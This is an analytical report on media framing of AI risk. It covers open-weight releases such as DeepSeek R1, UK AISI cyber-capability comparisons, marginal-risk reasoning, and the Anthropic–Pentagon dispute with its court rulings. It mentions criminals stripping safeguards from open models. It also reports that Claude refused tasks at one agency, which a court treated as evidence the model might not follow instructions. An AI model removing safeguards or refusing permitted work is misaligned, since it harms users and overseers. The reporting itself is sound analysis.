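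The 2024 debate was mainly about freedom versus irreversible spread. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* describes one school that warned of extraordinary risks and another that stressed innovation, public scrutiny and less concentrated power. But it also considers whether Chinese open models would replace American ones. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that debate about safety was giving way to talk of rapid innovation and competition between countries. It names Llama and the Chinese model R1 among the releases that made the competition seem more urgent.

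In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched recent American models at a much lower reported cost. American technology shares fell sharply. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into founding NASA. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, much of the coverage also presented the release "through a geopolitical lens".

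The Sputnik comparison leaves out the most unusual thing about R1, that its makers gave it away. The Soviet Union did not publish Sputnik's plans for American engineers to use. Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told CJR that DeepSeek's researchers were discussing technical problems with American colleagues online and seemed to regard R1 as a scientific advance they were proud to share. She also corrected the story about R1's cost, explaining that DeepSeek had stockpiled American chips early on and built on research that Silicon Valley had done with many more.

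Readers rarely heard this from DeepSeek itself. Zhou explained that Chinese entrepreneurs avoid English-language reporters because they expect to become "part of a US-China story", and that foreign outlets struggle to get journalists into China. The people best placed to dispute that framing therefore give up the chance to do so, partly because of the framing itself.

Several commentators objected to the word "Sputnik" but kept the idea of a race. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* said that R1 was not a Sputnik moment but that the next Chinese breakthrough could be. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* described "alarmism" among Western commentators, some of whom wrote that China was "leapfrogging" America. In Chinese state media, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) attributed the comparison to a "Cold War mentality",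 yet a few months later China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) measured China's progress by its gap with the US, which it put at about 3 per cent.

The danger that someone might strip out R1's safeguards received little attention in this coverage. When the story is framed as a race, the model is a sign of Chinese strength and the main question is who is ahead, so criminals' ability to alter the model doesn't make it more alarming.

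### OpenAI and Meta change their minds

OpenAI had not published a language model's weights since 2019, when it released GPT-2 after first holding it back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how the company announced a new open-weight model in 2025, promised to test whether it could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and then delayed it, citing safety concerns. OpenAI released the model in August 2025. The delay let the company present an open release the way companies prefer to present biological risks, as a danger that a prudent firm checks for in advance. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that this could set a useful precedent. But a company that releases open weights has to take all its precautions beforehand.

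In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Early in 2026, according to TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*, Meta seemed to abandon open models for proprietary ones. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, along with an essay in which Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

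Zuckerberg's essay combines the frames of freedom, concentrated power and American leadership, and news outlets emphasized different ones. Reuters led with competition against Chinese rivals. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) emphasized concentrated power, with "AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control" in its headline. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* emphasized personal freedom in its headline and placed a video about the "AI arms race" beside the text. Each summary fairly represents part of the essay, but they would give readers different ideas of what worries Zuckerberg.

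The frames also conflict. Zuckerberg says that safety comes from a balance of power in which nobody dominates, but he also wants America and its allies to stay ahead of China and supports export controls that slow Chinese labs. If he answered that democracies deserve the lead, he would be accepting that safety depends on who holds power as well as on how evenly it is spread, which is much the same as what advocates of restricted access say.

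Critics focused on Meta's interests. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even if those systems were fully open. The marketing site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's AI. Meta's interests are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it, since a company can profit from a true claim.

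On policy, Zuckerberg asked for fewer restrictions on training data and defended distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. He justified it by the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that in September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation of American models. Both sides were describing the same technique, so a reporter who simply calls it "learning" or "theft" adopts one side's frame.

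According to two unnamed sources in the Reuters story, the Trump administration had told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. This deserved a higher place in the story than second to last, because anyone worried that a release can't be reversed would have started with it.

### Four to seven months behind at what?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. This measurement shows how these frames alter a technical result.

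AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking exercises and several simulated networks. On the exercises, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the main simulated network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It called the network results weaker evidence and noted that the networks had no active defenders. It also wrote that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

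| Source | Who is behind whom | Says the tests were about hacking | Mentions the danger of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models behind closed ones | Yes | Yes |
| The Decoder | Open-weight models behind closed ones | Yes, in the headline | Yes |
| Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) | Open-weight models behind closed ones | Yes, in the first sentence | Yes |
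| Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* | Chinese developers behind American ones | Yes, below the headline | Yes |
| NDTV | Chinese models behind American ones | No | No |

AISI's post never mentions China, but both open-weight models were Chinese and the closed ones American, so NDTV and the Swedish site Dagens PS could describe the gap between them as one between countries. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare before criminals get similar tools without safeguards, whereas in a race between nations the obvious response to a shrinking lead is to build faster. NDTV quoted the White House adviser David Sacks saying that America must not let excessive regulation slow it down.

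NDTV also presented a result about hacking as one about AI in general. It quoted a technology executive who said the gap was "collapsing exponentially", because "what took 10 months now takes four". He had compared the top of the old range (6 to 10 months) with the bottom of the new one (4 to 7 months). Both ends of the range had fallen by about a third. Semafor mentioned the cyber tests in its first sentence but later brought up biological capabilities, which AISI hadn't tested.

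The general claim may still be true. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already used outside data to put the overall gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, and said the gap was narrowing. A reporter who wanted a headline about AI in general could have used that figure.

A gap in months is also easy to misread, because it measures how long ago the closed models reached a certain level, not how much better they are today. If the best closed models double some ability every four months, an open-weight model four months behind has half as much of it. If the doubling takes a year, the open-weight model has about 79 per cent as much. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

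Later tests still showed a gap. British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese model that prompted many of July's headlines. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models "by a wide margin" on offensive cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

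The phrase "catching up" is still in use after several such measurements. The Korea Times headlined an Associated Press story in September with the claim that China "closes technology gap with US", although the story reported that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in a general ranking since July. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans treat China's ambitions as achievements and single successes as typical, so no US lead ever seems large enough to allow for slowing down. She may underrate the evidence that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but a country can be catching up for years while remaining behind.

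### Compared with what?

To judge whether a release is dangerous, one needs to know its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds compared with what is already available. Marginal risk applies the idea of uplift to release decisions.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the risk that open models add. An analyst should describe the threat, the risk that exists without open models and the current defences, then give evidence of the added risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainty. The researchers applied these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that the studies weren't necessarily wrong, but could not show an increased risk on their own.

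The researchers reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made the images much easier to produce and had already harmed people. A story about "the risks of open AI" in general would hide this difference. The judgement on hacking also dates from February 2024, when the researchers knew of no attackers who had succeeded in using open models this way, and AISI's results make it a poor guide to 2026.

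How much danger an open-weight model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. GLM-5.2 adds a lot of hacking ability compared with a web search, but it may add less compared with closed models, since the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 got a great deal of work out of a closed one. However, Anthropic could ban them, which nobody could have done if they had been using a downloaded model. A model can also add danger by being cheaper, even if it is no more capable. AISI estimates that a long attack run that cost $85 with the closed models cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

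Marginal risk can also mislead if each model is compared only with the one before. Suppose five successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points. Each looks nearly harmless beside its predecessor, but together they add ten points. Kapoor and colleagues note that their method also doesn't weigh the added risk against the added benefits.

Nobody seems to have counted how often news stories discuss marginal risk, meaning what a new model would add to the tools attackers already have. Five reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that they rarely do. None of the stories by NDTV, Dagens PS, Reuters, The American Conservative and Shah (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models*, discusses it. Dagens PS comes closest, reporting that open models could give attackers "better" opportunities, but it doesn't say what they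 would be better than. Three of the five stories were mainly about Muse Glimmer or Zuckerberg's essay, and in those the marginal risk would have been fairly easy to assess. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a home computer with one graphics card, and much larger open-weight models were already free to download, so it probably gave attackers very little that they didn't already have.

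## How are military uses of AI presented?

News stories about military AI focus more on who may decide how an army uses it than on keeping it from the wrong people. Some writers warn of killer robots, and others of an arms race with China. Reporters covering wars have asked whether a person really judged each target. In 2026, many also covered a supplier that tried to limit how its customer used its AI.

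### Killer robots and hurried officers

The standard picture of a killer robot comes from the short film *Slaughterbots*. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, released it in November 2017 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, palm-sized drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them with a small explosive charge, and nobody can say who sent them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of pressure groups, showed it to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva that month to win support for a ban on such weapons.

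The film is about misuse, since its drones stay under their buyers' control and kill the people those buyers want dead. The phrase "killer robots" suggests machines that turn on their owners, which never happens in the film.

Reporting on the war in Gaza gave a very different picture. In April 2024 +972, a magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

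This dispute was about how much judgement people had exercised. Nobody claimed that a machine had fired by itself. Writers who use this frame blame commanders who accept a machine's suggestions too readily. They want more time, better evidence and a named person who answers for mistakes.

The full headline of Fox News' report on the 2026 war with Iran, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, includes the line that the military "says humans make final calls". That may reassure readers who are worried about killer robots, but it offers little information to anyone who remembers Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza, where people also made the final calls.

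The image of killer robots also leaves out what armies mostly do with large language models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Anthropic's model Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was using Claude to support its bombing of Iran. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put other commercial models, such as Grok, on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks.

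None of this is dramatic, but an analyst who relies on a wrong summary can send a missile to the wrong building even when no one uses an autonomous weapon.

### How much of the coverage is about weapons?

In the first half of 2026, weapons made up a fairly small part of the news about AI and defence. CARMA, a commercial media-monitoring firm, evaluated 6,006 articles about AI from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, gives these shares for the coverage of AI's role in defence:

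| Theme | Share |
|---|---|
| National security | 22% |
| Strategic competition | 19% |
| Military and defence applications | 12% |
| Government tensions | 12% |
| AI company involvement | 11% |
| Ethics versus national security | 9% |
| Government partnerships | 9% |
| Autonomous weapons | 6% |

Sanchis uses these figures to challenge the assumption that news about military AI is mainly about weapons. The conclusion is probably right, but the categories overlap. An article about Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons could be counted under government tensions, company involvement or ethics versus national security, which together make up 32 per cent. Sanchis doesn't explain how the analysts chose between categories or how often they agreed, so the 6 per cent for autonomous weapons may well be too low.

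The evidence that coverage of military AI grew is better. Defence and law enforcement rose from under 1 per cent of the AI uses described in 2025 to 6 per cent in early 2026. Coverage of military AI jumped when the war with Iran began and was still high at the end of June. Most of this coverage was negative, and it was more negative than the opinions of the 6,300 people CARMA surveyed.

### The arms race with China

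CARMA's figures also suggest that the "AI arms race" journalists describe is mostly competition in trade and industry, although the phrase implies that losing would be a military disaster. Competition between China and the United States made up 41 per cent of the geopolitical flashpoints in the coverage, compared with 17 per cent for the war with Iran. Export controls and the semiconductor race made up another 25 per cent. Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over, made up less than 1 per cent.

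In a report on military AI, the Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, pairs Xi Jinping's call for "complete self-reliance" in technology with Donald Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". The pairing makes China and the United States look like rivals in a race, though a country can become self-reliant without overtaking anyone, and Xi's words would also suit a government that fears losing access to foreign chips. The report also cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. Because this is a worldwide total, it doesn't show whether either country is ahead.

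Writers who describe military AI as a race usually assume that the rival has the same goal, that coming first brings a lasting advantage, and that any limit one side accepts helps the other. The last assumption fails if the technology is unreliable, because an army gains little by being first to field a weapon that selects the wrong targets. A limit can also benefit both sides if each fears that a faulty system could start a war neither wants.

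Officials and executives also use the race frame to show whose side they are on. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the frame came from Anthropic, the party asking for limits. Amodei's statement refusing the Pentagon's terms begins with the need to "defeat our autocratic adversaries", and he adds that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The posts in which Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the company's punishment don't mention China. They are about American troops, the Constitution and left-wing technology companies.

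The dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is hard to explain if the two are simply in a race. Reporters who keep that frame will ask which side conceded more or is playing for time, while those who drop it will ask what both governments fear and whether either can check that the other keeps its promises. All of these are fair questions. The United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear weapons for decades while negotiating about how to avoid using them.

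### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The main story about military AI in 2026 was a dispute between an American company and the US government. Both sides published their positions, and a lawsuit made emails and internal memos public, so readers can check the coverage against the documents. Most of the documents call the Department of Defense the Department of War, the name the Trump administration prefers.

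*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

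In his statement of 26 February 2026, Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. He wrote that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's systems are not reliable enough. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon research ways to make them more reliable.

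According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had "no interest" in either use but would not let any company dictate terms for operational decisions. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had never held up the military's use of Claude. By both accounts, they were arguing over a rule for cases that had not yet come up.

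Hegseth had met Amodei on 24 February and given him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would either designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated Claude as essential to it.

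On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the designation just over an hour later, also on social media. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), from the same day, said the company had heard nothing directly.

Hegseth announced a broader ban on Anthropic than his department later put in writing. His post declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, and Breaking Defense reported this in the first sentence of its article. The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, excluded the company only from supplying national security systems. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter left the vast majority of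 customers unaffected. On the morning the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Principled or obstructive?

Some outlets adopted Amodei's description of his refusal. O'Brien (2026), in an Associated Press story that Fortune published on 27 February, put his phrase "good conscience" in the headline and the first sentence. That wording presents the refusal as a moral stand and leaves out Amodei's practical reason, that the systems aren't good enough for weapons.

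Two days earlier, also in Fortune, the headline of Angelo (2026), *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*, described the company in its critics' words. The quotation marks mark "woke AI" as someone else's phrase, but it is still the first thing readers learn about Anthropic. The rest of the headline gives the penalty as $200 million, but Hegseth had also threatened to blacklist the company, which Anthropic later told a court could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

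Other outlets differed more sharply. The Daily Beast wrote in its own voice of a "retaliation campaign" against Anthropic. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, described a supplier "whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations". Fox News was more careful than either and attributed the frame to the administration, which it said had "framed the refusal as corporate insubordination".

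Both versions leave out how willingly Anthropic supplied the military. Amodei boasted that his was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks, and by January 2026 its rules for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Without these facts, the principled version makes the company sound like a conscientious objector, and the obstructive version makes it sound as if it wanted to supervise the war.

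Writers on both sides also got the terms wrong. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported that the Pentagon "wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance". The documents show that the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use and denied any interest in those two. A reporter may well doubt the denial, since few customers fight this hard for a right they don't plan to use, but should tell readers that this is a doubt. *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), from Senator Chris Coons' office, called the limits common sense and said Anthropic opposed autonomous operations "without a human-enabled off switch". Amodei's definition was wider, covering weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, which could include weapons with an off switch.

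The government presented Anthropic's position as a demand for a "veto". Hegseth wrote that the company wanted "veto power" over military operations, and Michael's memo justifying the designation claimed that it had demanded an approval role. Michael later explained that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that the company had tried to restrict operational decisions in any other way. The word "veto" has some basis, because an officer in the middle of an operation could find such a call intolerable even if the supplier considers the offer flexible, but it greatly exaggerates what Anthropic asked for.

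America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a better argument against Anthropic. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at this pro-Trump think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can hold officials to account but not suppliers. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Thayer's concern about dependence still has some support, since the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after announcing that it would drop the model.

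OpenAI's role doesn't fit either version of the dispute well. Breaking Defense noted that OpenAI reportedly shared Anthropic's two limits, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Pentagon deal around the time Anthropic lost its own. Either the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused from Anthropic, or the two companies' limits differed in substance. Amodei took the second view in a leaked memo to his staff, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Readers would need a comparison of the two contracts to tell whether the dispute was about weapons or obedience.

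The quarrel brought Anthropic much more attention. Its share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4 per cent in 2025 to 17 per cent in the first half of 2026, moving it from eighth place to second, according to CARMA. Sanchis, whose firm advises public-relations departments, treats the refusal as a publicity success, writing that Anthropic's "'good guy' positioning finally paid off". In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity. The increase in coverage doesn't show that publicity was the motive, particularly since the company stood to lose so much business.

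### Two courts, two meanings of "risk"

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Both courts issued temporary orders before their main rulings, and the press reported each as a win or a loss. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. As quoted in The Week, the Washington Post called this a "clear victory" in a "bitter power struggle", while Reuters explained that the law in question was meant to stop foreign sabotage. The Reuters sentence is more useful because it shows readers why the label was such a serious charge. Lin (2026) also wrote that the Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude.

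On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime. Lin had described the same dispute as a question of free speech. It is much easier to decide for the government when the dispute is presented as one company's financial losses against the needs of a military at war.

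The two main rulings came a month apart. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* and the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), describe the second ruling.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
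| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Possible failure of the product, whatever the maker intends |
| Claude's refusal of tasks at one agency | The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem | Evidence that Claude might not do what the military asks |
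| Anthropic's query about a military operation | The company had confirmed that it had no objection | A reason to doubt that Claude would work as expected |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin found that the limits existed only in writing, since Anthropic can't see how a model is used, change it or switch it off after delivering it to the Pentagon. The appeals court held that the company could build its limits into Claude through training. Both can be true. Anthropic could not disable Claude in the middle of a battle, but it could train a new version to refuse certain tasks before delivering it. The Pentagon tests each new version before use, and Lin noted that nobody had explained why those tests would miss such a change.

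The appeals court did not overrule Lin, but someone who read only the headlines would think that one court had called the Pentagon's case "illegal and baseless" and another had then found it sound. Steptoe explains that the appeals court accepted Lin's view that the law in her case requires a hostile motive and that Anthropic had none, but held that the other law doesn't require one. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the other law also required a hostile motive, and that Congress had meant threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. The meaning of "supply chain risk" that survived in court is therefore roughly "a product that may not follow its user's instructions", though most readers will still take the term as an accusation of treachery.

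Some outlets gave readers a political reason to discount the rulings. The Washington Times (2026) identified Lin as a Biden appointee, and the Washington Examiner noted that Trump had appointed two of the three appeals judges. These facts may be relevant, but they don't explain why the rulings differed under two different laws. An outlet's politics also didn't dictate its account. The Washington Times, a conservative paper, reported that Lin considered the ban "more a fit of rage than a well-founded policy".

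The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

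*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to refuse the rehearing and used Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world as part of its argument.

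## What do podcasts and commentators add to the news?

Podcast hosts and commentators seldom break stories about the dangers of AI. They mostly discuss what journalists and companies have already published, but at far greater length. An executive who is quoted for two sentences in a news report may speak for two hours on a podcast, with only the host to challenge them.

### How many people listen

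About a third of American adults get news from podcasts at least sometimes, with 10 per cent doing so often and 22 per cent sometimes (Pew Research Center, *Where Americans are getting their news in the digital age*, 2026). The survey covered 5,166 adults in the last week of August 2026 (Atske, *News Platform Fact Sheet*, 2026). Television (63 per cent) and news websites or apps (66 per cent) still reach about twice as many people. Email newsletters, which many commentators write, reach 34 per cent.

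The share of US adults who get news from podcasts at least sometimes rose from 22 per cent in 2020 to 32 per cent in August 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*. In 2025 it was 39 per cent among adults under 50 and 24 per cent among older ones. Of the 54 per cent of adults who ever got news from podcasts, even rarely, 61 per cent at least sometimes chose shows in which hosts or guests gave their opinions, which is about a third of all adults.

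Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting* cites a 2026 estimate that 45 per cent of Americans listen to or watch a podcast of any kind each week. Much of the recent growth has come from video. Podcasts have also overtaken talk radio, with 40 per cent of spoken-word listening time against 39 per cent, according to Edison Research figures in Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*. News podcasts are less widely used elsewhere. QOSHE's *Digital News Report 2025 spotlight*, a repost of an article adapted from the Reuters Institute's annual survey, puts weekly use at 9 per cent across 20 countries.

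Individual creators, many of whom also make podcasts, have a similar reach. Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* found that 21 per cent of American adults, and 38 per cent of those under 30, regularly got news from people with large followings on social media. Most (69 per cent) hadn't gone looking for it. Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) found that 27 per cent of people across 48 markets get news from creators each week. Audiences find creators easier to understand than traditional media but often less trustworthy and less impartial. In the United States, 15 per cent say creators meet most or all of their news needs, and only 3 per cent use nothing else. Someone who hears a podcast about rogue AI has therefore probably heard the story elsewhere too.

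### The guest sets the terms

After the interviews, a newspaper reporter can still choose a frame, call a second expert, check figures and cut false claims. Journalists supplied most of the frames in the newspapers that Zai and colleagues coded. On a podcast, the guest supplies far more of the interpretation, and the host has to spot doubtful claims while the guest is still talking.

Some shows check claims after the interview. The *New York Times*'s *The Ezra Klein Show* credits fact-checkers, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024) came with an edited transcript and links. But fact-checkers can correct a date much more easily than a forecast. Other shows rely more on the guest to be accurate. In December 2024 the BBC examined 15 health episodes of *The Diary of a CEO*, a very popular British interview show, and found an average of 14 harmful claims per episode that contradicted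 extensive scientific evidence. The show's production company replied that it researched its guests thoroughly and offered them freedom of expression. Nobody seems to have examined the show's AI episodes in the same way, and doing so would be harder because so many claims about AI are forecasts.

Well-known guests can also choose when to be interviewed. Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* took place a day before Meta's LlamaCon conference and two days before the company's financial results. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, knew some of the announcements in advance. Zuckerberg had also spoken to Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and technology executives at length, and Thompson referred readers to that interview for more detail about the models. Newspapers also interview executives around launches, but they usually quote someone else in the same article.

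The discussion of open-weight models changed between Patel's 2024 and 2025 interviews with Zuckerberg. The first has a chapter called "Dangers of open source", which lasts more than 16 minutes, about a fifth of the episode. The Dwarkesh Podcast chapter list for the second has no such title, but includes five minutes on "DeepSeek & China" followed by 14 minutes on "Open source AI". Chapter titles are a rough guide, since a host can raise dangers under any heading, but the change matches the shift in news coverage from irreversible spread to a race between nations. The second episode also carried an advertisement for Lambda, a company that sells access to open models, including Meta's Llama 4. There is no sign that this affected Patel's questions, but both the sponsor and the guest stood to gain from open models.

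### Four guests, four dangers

Four well-known interviews from 2023 to 2025 together cover all four hazards, and their guests disagree about who is dangerous and what to do. The biologist Kevin Esvelt appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on global risks. Zuckerberg made his first appearance on Patel's podcast. Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, spoke to Ezra Klein, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton spoke to Steven Bartlett on *The Diary of a CEO*.

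| Guest and date | Main frame | Evidence offered | Host's challenge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esvelt, October 2023 | Weapon in the wrong hands | Past groups that wanted mass death; estimates of how many people have the skills | Mostly requests to explain | Better masks, germ-killing light, less research that identifies new pandemic viruses |
| Zuckerberg, April 2024 | Check on concentrated power | The security record of open-source software | Whether the argument holds for biological weapons | Release models widely unless one proves too dangerous |
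| Buchanan, March 2025 | Race between nations | His experience in government | Why the government had prepared so little | Keep America's lead and restrict chip exports to China |
| Hinton, June 2025 | Machine out of control, with misuse alongside | His own judgement, analogies, a few figures | Little | Make companies do more safety research; regulate them |

Esvelt and Zuckerberg disagree most directly. Esvelt worries about how many people could cause a pandemic, so he sees danger in anything that spreads the ability. Zuckerberg favors spreading powerful AI because he worries that too few people will control it. He cited the security record of open-source software as evidence, so Patel was right to ask about biological weapons, where there is no software to repair. Zuckerberg allowed that Meta might find a model too dangerous to publish, but he set no threshold. Esvelt's masks and lamps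 are about the closest thing biology has to a software patch, and installing the lamps in enough buildings would take years.

Klein challenged Buchanan harder than the other hosts challenged their guests, but he accepted the main premise from the start. He opened by telling listeners that he believed the people in AI companies and government who kept warning him that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any mental work a person can) was close. Buchanan therefore didn't have to make that case to listeners who doubted it. He defended America's lead by quoting President Kennedy's 1962 speech on space, in which Kennedy said that the United States had to be in front to help decide whether space would be peaceful. Klein pressed him on what officials had done to prepare, especially for lost jobs.

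Hinton covered the widest range of risks. He began by separating misuse from loss of control, which many news stories don't do, and then discussed hacking, engineered viruses and autonomous weapons. He also made a fuller argument about war than newspaper readers usually get in one place. He argued that rich countries will invade poor ones more readily if they lose robots instead of soldiers, and he pointed out that the European Union's AI rules exempt military use.

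Hinton also said that cyberattacks had increased roughly twelvefold between 2023 and 2024, probably because chatbots make it easier to write fraudulent emails. An editor would have asked what the figure counted, since counting fraudulent emails gives a very different total from counting successful break-ins. Bartlett responded that swindlers had used AI to copy his face and voice for advertisements. Hinton added that he had spread his savings over three Canadian banks in case an attack brought one down. These stories are easier to remember than a statistic, but they don't help a listener judge the twelvefold rise.

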